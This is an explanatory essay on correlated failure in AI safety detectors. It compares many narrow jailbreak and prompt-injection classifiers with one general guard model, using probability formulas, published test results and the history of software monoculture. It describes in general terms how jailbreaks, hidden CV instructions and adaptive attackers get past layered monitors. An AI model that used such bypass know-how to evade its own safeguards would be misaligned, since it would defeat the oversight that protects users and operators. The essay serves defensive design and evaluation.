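# Correlated failure when one general model replaces many narrow attack detectors

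## What attack detectors do, and what changes when one model replaces many

Companies that build services on large language models usually add software that checks users' messages, the model's answers or the model's internal activity for attacks, and decides whether to stop the exchange. Engineers call this software a detector, a guardrail or a safeguard. Many services run a set of narrow detectors, each for one kind of attack or harmful content. Others use a general detector, a single language model that checks for every kind. The general design is simpler to run, but an attacker who gets past the one model may have got past the whole defence. This risk is called correlated failure, which means that detectors fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

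Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but they add attack detectors because this training is not enough. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge current training too fragile to rely on, and describe the monitors that Google DeepMind added to its Gemini models for that reason. *SoK*, a survey of such defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), formalises how a detector works with the model it protects. The detector reads a piece of content and returns "allow" or "block". On "block", a stock refusal replaces the model's answer. An attack therefore succeeds only if the detector allows the exchange and the protected model produces the harmful answer.

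### Attacks and errors

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. For example, the makers of an AI homework tutor might tell it never to give pupils finished answers. If a pupil gets it to write an essay by claiming to be a teacher preparing an answer key, the pupil has jailbroken it.

Prompt injection works through material that the model reads on someone's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this indirect prompt injection, because a third party plants the instruction and the user is often the victim.

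Suppose the recruiter now installs a detector for hidden instructions, and the candidate's sentence still gets through. That CV is a bypass, an input that the detector should block but doesn't. The opposite error is a false alarm, a harmless request that the detector blocks. Datta and Rajasekar (2025), in *JavelinGuard*, found a possible example in a public test set. Somebody had asked for help translating a historical novel for a class assignment. The prompt used rather pompous language that told the model to override earlier requests, and the test set labelled it a jailbreak. A detector that learns from such labels will block requests like this one.

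The attack success rate is the share of attempted harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer. If pupils try 200 disguised requests on the homework tutor and get 10 finished essays, the rate is 5 per cent. The detector may have let through 40 of the 200, and the tutor refused 30 of those. Wang and colleagues separately report the share that gets past the detector, which is useful for comparing detectors because refusals by the protected model also lower the attack success rate.

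### Where a detector sits

An input detector checks the request and any accompanying documents before the protected model processes them. It can stop an attack before the service uses any compute on an answer, but it has to predict what the answer would have been. An output detector checks the answer itself, so it can detect the actual harm. It must either wait for the full text or check it in pieces as the model generates it, and if it is given only the answer, it may fail to identify what the answer refers to.

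An exchange detector reads both the prompt and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced an input detector and an output-only detector with a single exchange detector, which first checks the prompt and then rechecks the conversation as each batch of the answer appears. Hired testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the replacement, roughly half the rate per query. The replacement used about 50 per cent more computation. Two vulnerabilities are a small number to base a rate on, and the two systems guarded different Claude models. Still, the result suggests that more detectors don't always give better protection, since one that saw the whole exchange did better than two that each saw half.

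Detectors can also read the protected model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A small classifier that does this is called a probe. It adds very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. It requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model over the internet cannot install one.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

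The oldest method is a rule that blocks any text containing a listed phrase or matching a pattern. Patterns work well for things with a fixed form, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They do badly against attacks in ordinary language because they match only specific wording and, as David C points out, there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction.

A small trained classifier instead learns from thousands of texts that its makers have labeled safe or unsafe. They adjust the classifier until its scores match the labels. The simplest model that Datta and Rajasekar built turns a text into vectors, averages them, and passes the average through one final layer to get a score. It has about 400 million parameters, and classifiers of that size run quickly on ordinary processors. A simple probe does much the same with activations. If *x* is the average of the activation vectors over the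 input, the probe computes σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The detector flags the input when that number exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer attacks through but raises more false alarms.

Such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025) and infers it from what the labelled examples have in common. A fine-tuned guard model, which is a language model with extra training in judging text, can read the policy. In the usual design, described in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the model takes in the text and a list of hazards, which the operator can replace, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with the categories violated. Current guard models typically have between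 1 and 9 billion parameters and need graphics processors to answer at a usable speed. Some accept whole rulebooks. The guard model in *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) was trained on policies of 1 to 100 rules, and it returns a short analysis followed by the identifiers of the rules that an AI agent broke. The same act, such as sending a document to an outside address, can break one company's policy but not another's.

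A prompted judge needs no extra training. The operator writes instructions for spotting attacks, gives them to a general-purpose language model along with the user's text, and reads the verdict. Kramár and colleagues did this with several Gemini models, and trying eight other wordings of the instructions brought no significant improvement. They warn that a judge as capable as the protected model could double the cost of serving each request. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

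### A service with five detectors

Consider an invented but ordinary case. A company offers an assistant that answers questions, reads uploaded documents and writes code. It runs five narrow detectors:

| Threat | What the detector reads | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak wording | User's message | Small trained classifier |
| Injected instructions | Uploaded documents | Small trained classifier |
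| Weapons requests | User's message | Small trained classifier |
| Malicious code | Model's answer | Small trained classifier |
| Leaked personal data | Model's answer | Text patterns |

The company plans to retire all five detectors and install one guard model with five written policies. Developers can already get ready-made policies of this kind. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of safety policies written as prompts for its guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard. The company could put all five policies into one prompt, or query the guard model five times with one policy each. Five queries would look like five detectors on an architecture diagram, but the same weights would process all of them.

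One reason to replace many detectors with one model is to save money, though whether it does depends on what the team runs today. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) estimated that checking 50,000 comments against four policies would cost about $1,137 with one language-model rater per policy and about $762 with all four policies in a single prompt, at some loss of accuracy. The separate prompts also contained worked examples, which probably explains part of the gap. But the company in the example would be replacing small classifiers and text patterns, so its computing bill would very likely rise, and any saving would have to come from engineers' time. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16 per cent of total computing in some of its launches.

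A better argument for using one general model is that it can use context. The malicious-code classifier's input includes a script that deletes files, but nothing to show that the user is an administrator clearing out an old server. A guard model that processes the whole conversation and the company's own rules can take this into account.

To change what a guard model blocks, its operator edits a written policy, whereas changing five trained classifiers means collecting new examples and retraining each one. OpenAI recommends its guard model for new or fast-changing harms and for teams with too few examples to train a good classifier. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) at Uber raised three practical objections to giving a general model a full description of what an assistant may do: someone must revise the description whenever the assistant's tools or prompts change,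 a medium-sized or large model that checks both input and output delays every reply, and a guardrail that stays fixed is unlikely to remain effective while attacks and ordinary users' behaviour keep changing. Researchers have also directly tested whether the merged detector catches as many attacks, and OpenAI concedes in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

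### Division of labour, overlap and the single model

In the company's present system, only the weapons classifier can catch a plainly worded request for weapons instructions. The jailbreak classifier finds no suspicious wording, the injection classifier has no document to check, and the two output detectors look for code and personal data in the answer and find neither. If the weapons classifier misses the request, the only remaining safeguard is the protected model's own refusal.

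That arrangement divides the labour among the company's five detectors, so the company has one chance to detect any given threat. People who count the boxes on a diagram easily mistake this for redundancy. The detectors do overlap a little by accident, since a weapons request in typical jailbreak wording would face two classifiers, but a plainly worded request would face only one.

Redundancy requires detectors to overlap, so that several check every input for every threat. Under an any-block rule, which stops an input if at least one detector flags it, the attacker must get past all of them with the same input. Each extra detector also requires more computing and adds its own false alarms.

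When a single model checks everything, there is one chance to catch the weapons request, the same as under the division of labour. A company that moves from five specialists to one guard model therefore loses no redundancy, but it does lose the benefit of having separate detectors. Five detectors with different training data and methods have different blind spots, so an attacker who finds a trick that works on the weapons classifier learns little about how to evade the patterns that look for phone numbers. A company whose detectors really overlapped loses more, because the number of chances to catch each threat falls from several to one.

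Real systems often fall between these arrangements. *PGuard* (2026) has nine output heads for nine tasks, all using the same input features, so a fault in those features reaches every head. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) calls a lone guard "a single point of failure" and recommends tiers, with a small model that screens all traffic and a larger one that reviews uncertain cases. Both models come from the same Qwen3.5 family and were trained on the same task, which is a reason to suspect that they miss some of the same inputs. A cascade like this saves money by sending only suspicious cases from a cheap detector to a more expensive one, so an attack that the first detector confidently classifies as harmless never reaches the second. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe allows everything that scores below a lower threshold, blocks everything above an upper one, and sends only the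 rest to a language model.

### Two failures with one name

Correlated failure in these systems can mean either of two things. The first is failure across threats, in which an attacker finds one way of presenting requests that gets past the guard model in every category, including weapons, malicious code and personal data. With five separate detectors, the attacker would probably have to find a new bypass for each. Replacing many detectors with one directly raises this risk, but the size of the increase has to be measured, because an error in applying the weapons policy may not carry over to the personal-data policy, even when the same model applies both.

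In a failure across layers, every layer misses the same input. For example, the input detector allows a weapons request, the protected model answers it, and the output detector passes the answer. This can happen with narrow detectors as well as general ones, depending on what the layers have in common. NIST cautions that detectors based on language models "may have correlated failures to the main models that they are monitoring". In practice, detectors are commonly close relatives of the models they guard. The exchange detector that Cunningham and colleagues tested was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 guarding Claude Opus 4.

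Correlated failure across threats and correlated failure across layers call for different remedies. A company could keep a separate model for each threat and still be vulnerable to an input that fools both its weapons detector and the protected model. Using two unrelated general detectors in sequence would help against the layered failure, but it would limit the damage across threats only if no single bypass worked on both detectors. Engineers can calculate either risk, but they need data on misses across different threats for the first and data on misses on the same input for the second.

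The term "universal jailbreak" can cause the same confusion. Cunningham and colleagues use it for a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on most of the target requests within one domain, in their case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak can be universal in this sense and still fail both on malicious code and against everyone else's detectors.

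## How to calculate the risk that detectors fail together

### One bypass, five categories

The company wants to replace its five narrow detectors with one guard model. Suppose that on any given day there is a 10 per cent chance that attackers know a bypass for a particular narrow detector, and the same chance that they know one for the guard model. A bypass for the weapons detector opens the weapons category, while a bypass for the guard model opens every category at once. Suppose also that attackers discover bypasses for the narrow detectors independently of one another.

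The chance that all five narrow detectors are working is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one category is open is 41 per cent. The chance that all five are open is 0.1⁵, which is 0.001 per cent, or one day in 100,000. With the guard model, the chance that at least one category is open and the chance that all five are open are both 10 per cent, because its categories open and close together.

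| Open categories | Five narrow detectors | One general detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 90% |
| 1 | 32.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.045% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% |
| Average number open | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If each open category costs the company £100,000, the expected loss is £50,000 under both designs. The spread differs, because the narrow detectors produce frequent small losses while the guard model produces rare losses with every category open at once.

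Whether failing together is worse depends on how the harm adds up. If a single serious leak would be enough for a regulator to close the service, leaks in further categories add no harm. The company should then prefer one general model with a 10 per cent chance of failing to five separate detectors with a 41 per cent chance that at least one fails, since some attackers will be satisfied with bypassing any of the five. People who worry about one bypass defeating everything tend to overlook this case.

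In other cases the harm grows faster than the number of open categories. An attacker who wants to use injected instructions to extract personal data needs detection to fail in two particular categories. The chance of that is 1 per cent with separate detectors and 10 per cent with the guard model. Repairs also get harder, because engineers can switch off document uploads for a day while they fix the injection detector, but with all five categories open they may have to switch off the assistant. If harm rises with the square of the number of open categories, so that five are 25 times as bad as one, the expected harm is 0.7 units with the narrow detectors and 2.5 with the guard model. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues make a related case for building software in several different versions to reduce risk when nobody knows how dependable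 the result will be.

Both columns of the table are extremes. A bypass for the guard model may open only some categories, and narrow detectors may share a base model or training data, in which case their bypasses won't turn up independently. Without the independence assumption, the 10 per cent figures show only that the chance of at least one open category is between 10 and 50 per cent, and the chance of all five is between 0 and 10 per cent. When failures tend to coincide, multiplying overstates the chance that at least one detector fails and understates the chance that they all do. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, they both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened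 the association. So five narrow detectors fine-tuned from one small model might behave more like the right-hand column than their number suggests.

The guard model's chance of failing needn't be 10 per cent either. At 4 per cent, the average number of open categories would fall to 0.2. But to match five independent detectors on the risk of total failure, that chance would have to be 0.001 per cent, and no realistic gain in accuracy would lower it that far.

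### Two detectors on the same input

Failure across layers needs a different calculation, which uses miss rates instead of the chance that a bypass is known (the 10 per cent above). A detector's miss rate is the share of attacks in a given collection that it lets through.

Suppose two detectors check the same inputs under an any-block rule, and their miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. If they miss independently, the share of attacks that gets past both is *p*₁*p*₂. In general it is:

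joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂))

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of ones and zeros, one per detector, that record which attacks each detector missed. It is 0 when the misses are independent, positive when they tend to coincide, and negative when each detector tends to catch what the other misses. The formula is exact because it follows from the definition of ρ, which is the covariance of the two columns divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the joint miss rate minus *p*₁*p*₂, and each standard deviation is √(*p*(1−*p*)). Rearranging gives the formula above. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use the formula to define what a company gains by stacking jailbreak defences.

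For two detectors that each miss 5 per cent of attacks, it gives these results:

| ρ | Joint miss rate | Chance that the second detector misses what the first missed | Chance that at least one of 100 random attacks gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 34% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% | 96% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 99% |

At a correlation of 0.6, twelve times as many attacks get through as simple multiplication would predict. The second detector still helps, because 3.1 per cent of attacks get through instead of 5 per cent. Alotaibi and Ahmed likewise say that correlation shrinks the gain from another layer but doesn't remove it, as long as the new layer blocks something the old one lets through.

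The better the detectors, the more the correlation matters. If two detectors each miss 1 per cent of attacks and fail independently, both will miss 0.01 per cent of attacks. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to 0.31 per cent, about thirty times as much. A company that multiplies its detectors' miss rates is therefore likely to underestimate the risk by a larger factor when its detectors are excellent than when they are mediocre.

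These correlations are realistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested components that approve or block the actions an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database. On 560 actions that should have been blocked, two language-model judges each missed 10.5 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 5.2 per cent, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. One of the judges shared far fewer misses with a set of 174 text-matching rules. The rules missed 13.4 per cent by themselves, so independence would give a joint miss rate of 1.4 per cent, and the actual rate was 1.3 per cent. That rate rests on seven shared misses, and Yang reports finding no correlation for such pairs, which is weaker than showing that they are independent.

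Yang also converts joint miss rates into the number of independent layers that would do equally well. For two detectors with the same miss rate *p*, this number is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of *p*. It is 2 for two independent detectors, 1.3 for Yang's two judges, and about 1.2 for the pair in the table with a correlation of 0.6.

The same formula applies to false alarms, but here correlation reduces the total, because either detector can block a harmless request on its own. If two detectors each block 2 per cent of harmless requests, together they block 4 per cent when their mistakes are independent and 2.8 per cent when the correlation is 0.6. A very different second detector is therefore likely to catch more attacks but also to block more harmless requests.

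With many layers, the chance that all of them fail can vary enormously depending on how correlated their failures are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that has a 1 per cent chance of failing with ten techniques that each have a 10 per cent chance. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10 per cent, and the single technique is ten times safer. Even a 2 per cent chance of a common cause that disables all ten at once is enough to make them less safe than the single technique. The correlations between pairs aren't enough to calculate the risk for ten layers, because three detectors can look independent two at a time and still all fail together more often than independence predicts.

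### When a low correlation means total overlap

People tend to read correlation on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.1 as next to nothing. For detectors with very different miss rates that reading is wrong. Two detectors can't both miss more attacks than the better one misses by itself, and this puts a ceiling on ρ. If *p*₁ is the smaller miss rate, the ceiling is:

maximum ρ = √(*p*₁(1−*p*₂) / (*p*₂(1−*p*₁)))

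The highest possible correlation between two detectors' misses is 1 when their miss rates are equal, and lower when the rates differ. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a guard model that let 3 per cent of attack attempts succeed and a check for odd-looking text that let 74 per cent succeed. With these miss rates, the highest possible correlation is about 0.10. At that value, the text check misses everything the guard model misses, so the joint miss rate is 3 per cent, the same as for the guard model alone. An engineer who took a correlation of 0.10 to mean that the two were nearly independent would wrongly expect the text check to block some of the attacks that the guard model misses.

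Something similar happened with another pair in the same tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately and compared which harmful requests succeeded. The correlation between the guard model and a filter with a 72 per cent failure rate was only 0.11, but that is the highest value possible for those two failure rates, and it means that every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter. The guard model failed on only about nine of 300 attempts, so this is weak evidence about the pair, but it shows that two detectors can have a low correlation and still fail together.

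The problem is older than computing. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, illustrate it with a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. Of 199 vaccinated patients 2 died, and of 158 unvaccinated patients 19 died. Vaccination and survival were plainly connected, yet the correlation is only 0.23. The reason, they show, is that this coefficient measures how close two events are to being the same event. It can reach 1 only if they are equally common. They recommend alternatives, including Cole's coefficient, which for positively related events divides the covariance by the largest value it could have taken:

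Cole's coefficient = (joint rate − *p*₁*p*₂) / (smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂)

For the smallpox data it is 0.83. For the guard model and the odd-text check at their ceiling it would be 1.

Correlation is most misleading when used to compare pairs of detectors. Suppose one pair has miss rates of 10 and 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.3, and another has miss rates of 3 and 74 per cent and a correlation of 0.1. In the first pair, adding the second detector cuts the miss rate from 10 per cent to 3.7. In the second pair, adding the weaker detector leaves the miss rate at about 3 per cent, even though the lower correlation makes that pair look more diverse. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in their data on AI agents and reproduced it on two other computing setups. The simplest safeguard when choosing detectors is to compare the joint miss rate with the better detector's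 own miss rate. If the two are equal, the other detector adds no protection against those attacks, whatever the correlation.

### Three questions that sound alike

The correlation between two detectors depends on the set of attacks used to calculate it, so it can be high for one set and low for another. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people who test layered defences have been confusing three questions, and admit that an earlier version of their own work made the same mistake.

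One test checks whether attackers can get the same harmful requests past each detector when they attack it separately. For each request on a list, a tester looks for a wording that gets past detector A, then starts again and looks for one that gets past detector B. The tester then compares which requests succeeded against each detector. If a request for help with weapons succeeded against both, attackers can get that help past either detector, though there may be no single prompt that gets past both.

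Another question is whether the detectors fail on the same input. To test this, the tester gives both detectors the same prompts and counts the ones that both let through. The joint-miss formula applies to this count. If the formula is used with a correlation from separate attacks, the result has no clear meaning, because the two results in each pair don't come from the same prompt.

We still need to know what gets through when someone attacks the complete running system, with every detector and the protected model in place, because this is the situation a company faces.

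Two detectors can fail together by one measure but not by another. Attackers may be able to beat each detector on every request in the list, yet never beat both with the same input. For example, a prompt must be fluent to pass a filter for unnatural text, but fluency doesn't hide its meaning from a guard model. Two detectors might also miss the same prompts in a standard test set, while attackers who work on each one separately get weapons requests past only the first and malicious code requests past only the second.

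An assembled system can behave differently from what same-input tests of its parts would predict, because the parts affect one another. Some safeguards add to or alter the prompt before passing it on, so the next component receives a different input from the one it was tested on. An attacker also has to find one prompt that works against every component at once, which may be much harder than finding a separate prompt for each. Calculations from the parts could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests they underestimated it, with 57 per cent of attempts succeeding against six assembled safeguards, compared with the 47 per cent expected from separate tests.

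### Attackers don't draw at random

All the calculations so far treat attacks as if they came out of a hat. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, defend the use of probability against deliberate attackers. The attacker may know exactly what they are doing, but the defender doesn't know who will attack, when, or with what, and probability is the right tool for that uncertainty. Their formula for two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for break-ins, shows where the attacker comes in:

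joint miss rate = Σ *P*(*x*) θ_A(*x*) θ_B(*x*)

The sum runs over every possible attack *x*. *P*(*x*) is the chance that the next attack is *x*, and θ_A(*x*) and θ_B(*x*) are the chances that detectors A and B miss it. If attacks that are hard for one detector also tend to be hard for the other, the sum is higher than the product of the two average miss rates. The detectors' designers have some control over the θ terms, but the attacker controls *P*(*x*).

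Suppose 0.25 per cent of a company's test attacks get past both its detectors. Somebody posts one of these attacks online, and the following week nearly all attacks on the service are copies of it. The joint miss rate for that week is close to 100 per cent, although neither detector has changed. Littlewood and Strigini note that attacks differ from accidents in this way, because intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. They suggest the average time until the first successful intrusion as one simple measure of security.

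By that measure, low correlation still helps. An attacker who tries random attacks from the test collection needs 400 attempts on average to get one past two independent detectors with 5 per cent miss rates, and about 32 if the correlation is 0.6. Automated attackers can make 400 attempts quickly, though, unless the service limits attempts or bans accounts. If a share *s* of inputs gets through, the chance of at least one success in *n* random attempts is 1 − (1−*s*)ⁿ. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same expression for the chance that a service will receive at least one query above a given level of risk.

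Attackers who try more queries also find better ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely individual queries were to draw dangerous information from a model, and found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. From 900 queries, they forecast the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86 per cent of their misuse tests. Attackers who learn from failure, which their simulated attackers didn't, are likely to find the most effective queries sooner.

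OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that a capable adversary can probe every layer and target its weakest point, so many weak layers are little harder to defeat than one. On this view, a company with a limited budget may do better to build one very strong layer. This supports choosing one good general detector over many weak ones. But the argument assumes that the attacker can find a hole in each weak layer and that one attack can fit all the holes. Differences between detectors are meant to prevent the latter. OscarD also grants that a layer may delay the attacker or raise an alarm before it fails.

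Even without an attacker, miss rates can change sharply when the inputs change. The text-matching rules that Yang tested missed about 6 per cent of dangerous actions in two collections and 53 per cent in a third, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules were not written for. Yang did not test an adaptive attacker, and warns that two components that look independent on such data may offer no protection against an attacker who targets the cases both miss.

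A company can protect its calculation against changes in the mix of attacks by measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend. Within any type, the joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two detectors' miss rates. Suppose detector A misses 2 per cent of jailbreaks and 20 per cent of prompt injections, and detector B does the reverse. If the two types are equally common, each detector misses 11 per cent overall, and judging by those averages alone, the joint miss rate could be as high as 11 per cent. The separate figures show that it can't exceed 2 per cent, whatever the mix. If an attacker switches entirely to prompt injection, A's miss rate rises to 20 per cent, but B still misses only 2 per cent. The 2 per cent limit may not hold if the attacker finds a kind of prompt injection that B misses more often than the ones in its test set.

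## What shared and redundant software has shown about joint failure

Decades before anyone screened traffic with a language model, security specialists disputed whether it is dangerous for most computers to run the same software, and reliability engineers tested whether programs written by different people for the same job fail on different inputs. Their work gives some idea of how often supposedly separate systems fail together in practice, which we can't learn from the formulas alone.

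### The case against monoculture

A software monoculture is a group of systems that run the same software and so share its flaws. The term comes from farming, where a single blight can destroy a field planted with only one crop. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made a well-known case against software monoculture in *CyberInsecurity*. They focused on Microsoft Windows, which made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

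Geer and colleagues argue that an attacker has to know less when most computers run the same software. The author of a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, normally has to allow for whatever software the next computer runs. When nearly every computer runs Windows, one flaw is enough to reach nearly all of them. The Nimda and Slammer worms attacked millions of Windows machines this way, and Geer and colleagues call the result a cascade failure. Microsoft's patch for the flaw that Slammer used was six months old when the worm struck, but many users hadn't installed it.

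Geer and colleagues then distinguish redundancy from diversification. Redundancy means keeping spares, such as a backup generator, and works well against random faults. It does little against a cascade, because spare computers with the same flaw are vulnerable to the same worm. Diversification means using different kinds of system, so that an attack on one leaves the others running. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or a government. The trade association that published their report had already criticised Microsoft during the US antitrust case, but Geer and colleagues say their argument applies to any product with similar dominance.

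By this reasoning, running a second copy of a guard model protects a company against server failure but provides almost no protection against a bypass, because an input that fools the original will very likely fool the copy.

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, later listed flaws in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010). He wrote that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. He also thought that two systems provide too little variety to matter, whereas South American potatoes come in hundreds of varieties. According to Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, companies that choose a monoculture anyway usually do so because a single system costs less to maintain and to train staff on.

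The objection about variety is weaker for overlapping detectors than for operating systems. Each computer runs one operating system, so if half an office switches from Windows to another system, a Windows worm still reaches the other half. Overlapping detectors all check every input, so one good alternative detector can add more protection to a layered defence than an alternative operating system can add to a network of computers.

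### Which attacks diversity stops

Birman and Schneider (2009) argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that the conventional view of monocultures oversimplifies and misleads. In 2007 they had held a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put virtually identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks into three classes. The table's last column adds the nearest equivalent of each class for attack detectors.

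| Attack class | What the attacker exploits | Effect of a monoculture | Nearest equivalent for detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a computer | Helps the defender, because experts can perfect a single setup | A badly chosen threshold or an outdated policy |
| Technology | Errors in the software itself | Helps the attacker, because every copy has the same error | A blind spot in the guard model |
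| Trust | Computers that trust one another too readily | Helps the defender, because a diverse network offers more ways in | One weak detector that opens a path to the rest of the service |

Workshop participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common, but had no data to confirm this. On that assumption, Schneider recommended that the Air Force go ahead with its monoculture and prepare for more technology attacks, since attackers would turn to those once the easy configuration attacks stopped working.

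The proposed defence was artificial diversity, in which a tool randomly rearranges each copy of a program, for instance by changing where it stores data in memory, without changing what the program does. An attack that depends on those details will then probably fail, but a failed attack usually crashes the program, so the defender still has an outage. Copies that differ are also harder to debug. Artificial diversity gives no protection against flaws in a shared standard, because every version has to implement that standard. Detectors may have a similar limitation. Even two detectors that differ greatly inside have to interpret the same sentence, and if its meaning is ambiguous, both may get it wrong.

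Trust attacks complicate the case for many narrow detectors. If compromising one computer gives an attacker access to the others, using five different computers gives the attacker five different ways in. The company's five narrow detectors similarly made it more likely that at least one category would be open to attack.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs receive the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. The idea dates from 1978, but its cost largely confined it to safety-critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

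The method's expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, a majority of them will fail on only about three inputs in a million. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the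 same million random inputs and checked the answers against a 28th program, which they trusted after several million earlier tests.

The students' programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. To test independence, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate, *p*₁ to *p*₂₇, and calculated how often several would fail together by chance:

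chance that none fails: *P*₀ = (1−*p*₁)(1−*p*₂) … (1−*p*₂₇)

chance that exactly one fails: *P*₁ = *P*₀ × (*p*₁/(1−*p*₁) + … + *p*₂₇/(1−*p*₂₇))

chance that two or more fail: 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁

If these programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They failed together on 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

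Programmers who lived far apart still made the same mistakes. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Some other pairs failed together about as often as independence predicts. Programs 6 and 22, for example, failed together 15 times, compared with about 11 expected by chance.

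Some shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers work with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. But *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many of the faults that made programs fail together looked unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the code. These faults were connected by what the programs had to compute for those inputs.

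Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students had attacked their experiment. Knight and Leveson quote the critics as calling the programming process casual, the programs small and the testing inadequate. The critics also said that a stricter experiment at UCLA had found very few identical faults.

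Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults in the code and, as far as its papers showed, had never tested whether the programs failed together. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate checkpoints, so its programmers had less freedom to differ. Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a NASA study in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. The NASA group, which included one of their critics, also found that the failures were not independent.

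Redundancy still helped in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's, the average program failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs and the average majority of three on 0.004 per cent, or 40 in a million. In the NASA study, the rate fell from 0.6 per cent to 0.02 per cent. But if Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed on only about one input in a million. Knight and Leveson said that multiplying the programs' failure rates overestimates the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method doesn't work.

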